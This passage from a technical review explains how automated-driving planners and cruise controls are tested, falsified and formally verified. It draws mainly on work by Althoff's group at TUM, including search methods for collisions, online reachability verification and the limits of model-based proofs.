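Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) are more critical. In *SafePlanner*, they list the group's 2018 and 2019 papers among methods that nobody has applied in practice to "actual business-grade ADS" (commercial-quality automated driving systems). With their own search, designed around the planner of Baidu's Apollo system, they found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes.

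At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the vehicle got stuck or failed to complete its task. In one case, Apollo recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. The planner no longer registered that the car was at a stop sign, and the car never drove on. A search for small drivable areas would find such a fault only by chance, because the car can get stuck with plenty of room around it.

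A tester can check whether a generation method makes planners fail by running the same planners on each scenario before and after the method changes it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different method this way, one that edits traffic from a learned model so that one vehicle endangers the vehicle under test. Planners based on machine learning failed more often on the edited scenarios than on the originals. Each edited scenario also comes with a trajectory that avoids the danger. Zeng and colleagues left Scenario Factory 2.0 out of their comparison because it leaves the motion of the vehicle under test to a separate planner. A tester could run the same before-and-after test on the 1,402 scenarios from 2020, because each started as an easier version in SUMO.

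## How do testing and falsification relate to formal verification?

A test shows how a planner behaves in the scenarios the tester has chosen. Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the planner violates its specification. One such scenario disproves the claim that the planner always meets the specification, but failing to find one does not prove the claim. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the assumptions allow.

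Althoff's group does all three. In 2019, it even tried to falsify one of its own systems for which it already had a proof.

### Four cruise controls

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind slower traffic. In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2019), Koschi, Pek and colleagues try to make such systems run into the car ahead by varying only how that car accelerates and brakes. They treat each system as a black box, so their search uses its reactions but not its code.

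Random driving rarely ends in a collision. The search therefore aims for states that are easier to reach, in which the following car could no longer avoid a collision if the car ahead braked fully. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, and one travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m. If the faster car follows the slower one at less than 18.75 m, the state is already unsafe. (The actual calculation also allows for the time it takes to build up braking force.)

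The forward search starts from safe states and tries many behaviours of the car ahead. Once it reaches an unsafe state, it makes the car ahead brake fully. The backward search starts from unsafe states and works back in time towards a safe one. Because it cannot run an unknown controller in reverse, it guesses the earlier accelerations, simulates forwards with the real controller, and discards any guess that does not lead to an unsafe state.

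| Cruise control | Collisions in 100 random simulations | In 100 forward searches | In 100 backward searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback controller | 1 | 94 | 100 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 11 | 13 | 100 |
| Controller with collision avoidance | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last row shows how little an unsuccessful search proves. The backward search found a collision every time, after 0.29 s of computation on average, but a developer who had seen only the 200 runs without a collision might have trusted the controller to avoid them. In one example, the car is travelling at 42.9 m/s, 238 m behind a car travelling at 18.9 m/s. The car ahead brakes to a standstill, as it might for a traffic jam, and the following car hits it at 2.7 m/s. Earlier braking would have prevented the collision. Koschi and colleagues assumed that the controllers react without delay, which favours the controllers.

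The fourth system was the group's own, and it came with a formal guarantee. If it cannot find an input that keeps a safe distance, it switches to a predefined emergency braking manoeuvre. The backward search still exposed an error in the code generation, the step that turns the design into a program. The proof had covered the design but not this step. After the group corrected the error, the search found no more collisions.

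### Searching for a planner's failures

A motion planner also steers and must handle several vehicles at once, so there are far more situations to search. In *Falsifying Motion Plans of Autonomous Vehicles with Abstractly Specified Traffic Scenarios* (2023), Klischat and Althoff narrow the search by letting the tester specify both a manoeuvre and a failure. In one example, a car merges from a slip road into the gap ahead of the vehicle under test, and the vehicle under test then hits it. The tester writes this as a sequence of scenes, with permitted ranges for distances, speeds and durations.

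The program then computes reachable sets for all vehicles. It works forwards through the scenes and removes states that violate a condition. Next, it works backwards from the failure and removes states from which the vehicles cannot reach the later scenes. The remaining states determine which accelerations each surrounding vehicle may use at each time step.

Suppose a car starts at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and must be 60 to 80 m further on after 4 s. If it accelerates at a during the first second and at the full 5 m/s² afterwards, it covers

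(10 + a/2) + 3 · (10 + a) + 22.5 = 62.5 + 3.5a metres.

The vehicle can cover at least 60 m only if its acceleration a is no lower than about −0.7 m/s². Harder braking in the first second would make the required position unreachable, so the program excludes it immediately. Without the backward step, the program might simulate several more seconds before detecting this.

A Monte Carlo tree search then chooses among the permitted accelerations. It builds a tree of decisions, including how long each scene lasts, where the vehicles start and how they accelerate. In each round, the search follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new decision, completes the scenario with random choices, and credits the resulting score to every decision on the branch. The planner reacts throughout the scenario, and the program updates the permitted accelerations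 after each step.

The score is higher for scenarios that follow the specification for longer and for those with a short time-to-collision. Time-to-collision only guides the search, because a run counts as successful only if the planner fails.

Klischat and Althoff tested a planner that samples possible trajectories over the next 3.5 s, chooses the best collision-free one, and replans every 0.175 s. They specified seven highway scenarios with two or three other vehicles and ran the search 18 times on each, with a limit of 45 minutes per run. The search found the specified failure in 100 of 126 runs (79%). Without the backward step, it succeeded in 15 runs (12%). With two other values for the bonus, the full method succeeded in 92 and 102 runs, so the improvement does not depend on careful tuning.

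The success rate varied considerably between scenarios. In the hardest one, where the vehicle under test merges from a slip road and hits the car ahead, only seven of 18 runs found the failure. At that rate, the probability that five runs would all miss it is about 9%, or (11/18)⁵.

Klischat and Althoff inspected the failures and attributed most of them to incorrect predictions and too few candidate trajectories. The planner predicted that other vehicles would accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², so its predictions could miss ordinary braking. This gives a developer something specific to fix, but it also makes this planner fairly easy to make fail. Klischat and Althoff did not test a second planner or check whether a better one could have avoided each collision.

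### Checking each plan while driving

Althoff and Dolan argue in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014) that simulation cannot guarantee safety because a traffic scene can develop in infinitely many ways. Pek, Koschi and Althoff write in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are also too many traffic situations to verify them all in advance, even after grouping similar ones. The group therefore uses online verification, which checks each planned motion before the car executes it.

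The program computes every position the car might occupy while following the plan, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances such as wind and rough roads. It does the same for all other road users. In the 2014 version, other vehicles may accelerate, brake and steer in any way up to a maximum acceleration. They may not reverse, leave the road, cross into lanes for oncoming traffic, or exceed the speed limit by more than a set percentage. If the car's possible positions never overlap with those of another road user at the same time, none of the allowed behaviours can cause a collision.

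Each plan must also end with the car stopping in a safe place. The car adopts a new plan only once the program has verified all of it, including the stop. Until then, it follows the previous verified plan. A car that starts with a verified plan therefore always has one to follow.

Althoff and Dolan call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car will not cause a collision. Other road users may still cause one, for example by driving into the back of the car in a traffic jam.

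They tested the method with a Cadillac from Carnegie Mellon University on a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh. The car performed a double lane change 27 times at 7.5 m/s, about half of them over potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle it drove around and the two vehicles in the oncoming lane existed only in software, so that a failure could not cause a real crash. The program verified the manoeuvre when the second vehicle was far enough away. It rejected the manoeuvre when that vehicle was 25 m closer, so the car would have to follow its previous plan and stop behind the obstacle.

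Verifying a 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s. For emergencies, such as a child stepping into the street, Althoff and Dolan wanted a result within about 0.1 s, which was not yet possible. Pek describes existing online verification as "not yet ready for autonomous vehicles", partly because of its speed. A planner that updates its plan 20 times a second leaves only 50 ms for each check. Many approaches also provide no alternative when a plan is unsafe.

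*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, presents a version for arbitrary urban traffic that does supply such alternatives and works as a safety layer for existing motion planners. It again guarantees legal safety, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, TUM's press release on the paper, Althoff says the software prevented accidents and brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies, without making it drive any worse. The group established this by testing the verification software in simulations based on recorded drives in Munich.

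### Why test a verified vehicle?

Althoff and Lutz write that formal methods can reduce the amount of testing but "also require interesting driving situations for validation purposes". According to Klischat's thesis, one reason is that even a formally safe system will have to pass simulations before release, to rule out coding or modelling errors. The group's own cruise control had an error of this kind. Klischat adds that formal methods can restrict the choice of software or hardware, and expects developers to combine them with testing.

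More recently, Finkeldei, Althoff and colleagues wrote that developers need tests beyond the scenarios in UN and EU regulations. They consider falsification an efficient way to find faults but say that its scenarios often lack realism and variety. Althoff's publications therefore give testing a lasting role, although he holds that testing, unlike proof, cannot guarantee safety.

Testing also covers aspects of driving that a safety proof does not, such as excessive caution. If the program overestimates the area that other road users could occupy, it will reject safe gaps, and the car may brake or wait unnecessarily. Simulations can measure how often this happens.

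### Drivers who break the rules

The guarantee from formal verification covers lawful traffic, but the group's scenario generator produced a car that ignores the right of way of the vehicle under test. The proof may not cover such drivers.

Whether the proof covers drivers who break traffic rules depends on which rules the prediction uses. The 2014 version does not include right of way, so it allows for a car that fails to yield. Althoff and Dolan explain that omitting a rule never invalidates the proof, but it enlarges the area that other road users might occupy and so forces the automated vehicle to drive more cautiously. A vehicle that never relied on anyone yielding could wait a long time at a busy junction. Adding right of way to the prediction would let it drive on, but the proof would no longer cover drivers who ignore that rule.

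Althoff and Dolan reduce this problem by no longer assuming that a road user will follow a rule once the sensors detect that user breaking it. In one of their virtual situations, a vehicle leaves the oncoming lane after 5.9 s. The program stops assuming that the vehicle will stay in that lane, and the Cadillac plans to brake. The new prediction shows that the Cadillac will have stopped before the other vehicle can reach it.

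Detection can also come too late. In the group's 2019 intersection scenario, the vehicle under test approached at 7.1 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it would need 5 m to stop. If the prediction assumes that the other car will yield, and the sensors detect otherwise 3 m before the vehicle reaches that car's path, braking alone will not keep the vehicle out of it. A collision would not contradict the guarantee, because the other driver would have caused it, but a simulated scenario can still show how well the vehicle copes.

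A tester of a verified vehicle should check whether the other drivers in a scenario obey the rules assumed in the proof. If they do and the vehicle still collides, either the code must contain an error or the simulation must not match the proof's assumptions. If another driver breaks a rule, the collision may be compatible with the proof.

The generator does not sort scenarios in this way. Klischat writes that it explicitly accounts for only simple traffic rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and leaves for future work scenarios in which other road users break certain rules or almost do. Althoff and Lutz mention research on formalizing traffic rules so that a program can determine whether the vehicle under test caused a crash. Such a program could also sort the scenarios.

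### Does the model match the car?

A proof about a model applies to a real car only if the model covers how the car behaves. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) similarly objects that results from model-based falsification, including any guarantees, do not automatically carry over to the actual implementation. It cites the group's 2018 scenario generator and cruise control study. The cruise control with the faulty code supports this objection, although falsification exposed the fault. Even there, the simulated cars followed a simple formula for position and speed, so the search could not have revealed a problem with the brakes or tyres.

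Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, question whether Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, another formal model, which defines a safety envelope around the vehicle, can be implemented in the real world. They also see gaps in testing. A tester who tries only selected values for speed or rainfall may miss a failure between them, and experts who compile scenarios cannot guarantee a complete list.

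The group answers the objection by building uncertainty into the model and comparing the model with measurements. If the real car does something the model does not allow, engineers enlarge the uncertainty until the model includes that behaviour. Checking whether a model covers the measured behaviour is called conformance checking.

Althoff and Dolan used a simplified model of the Cadillac with one front and one rear wheel. It matched the measured position and heading very well, but the turning rate and front-wheel angle deviated slightly because the model ignored effects such as steering delays. To cover such differences, they added disturbances that can take any value within fixed limits at any moment. One of these changes the car's turning rate by up to 0.2 rad/s² in either direction. If a test drive revealed a disturbance of 0.25 rad/s², engineers would raise the limit to at least that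 value. The car's predicted area would grow, and the program might then reject a narrow gap it had previously accepted.

In 2014, Althoff and Dolan left the extensive test drives needed to validate the limits to future work. They expected more variation at other locations and in different weather. Such drives can show that a limit is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough for every road and every set of tyres. The formal proof therefore has to assume that the limits are wide enough, and only testing can support that assumption.

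Some of the limits were probabilistic. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan used a range that contains 99.7% of sensor readings if the errors are normally distributed. They acknowledge that with such limits, verification can guarantee safety only with a certain probability.

Wider limits do not help if the sensors miss a cyclist altogether. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect all relevant road users. The group's test scenarios cannot check this assumption because they leave out the sensors.
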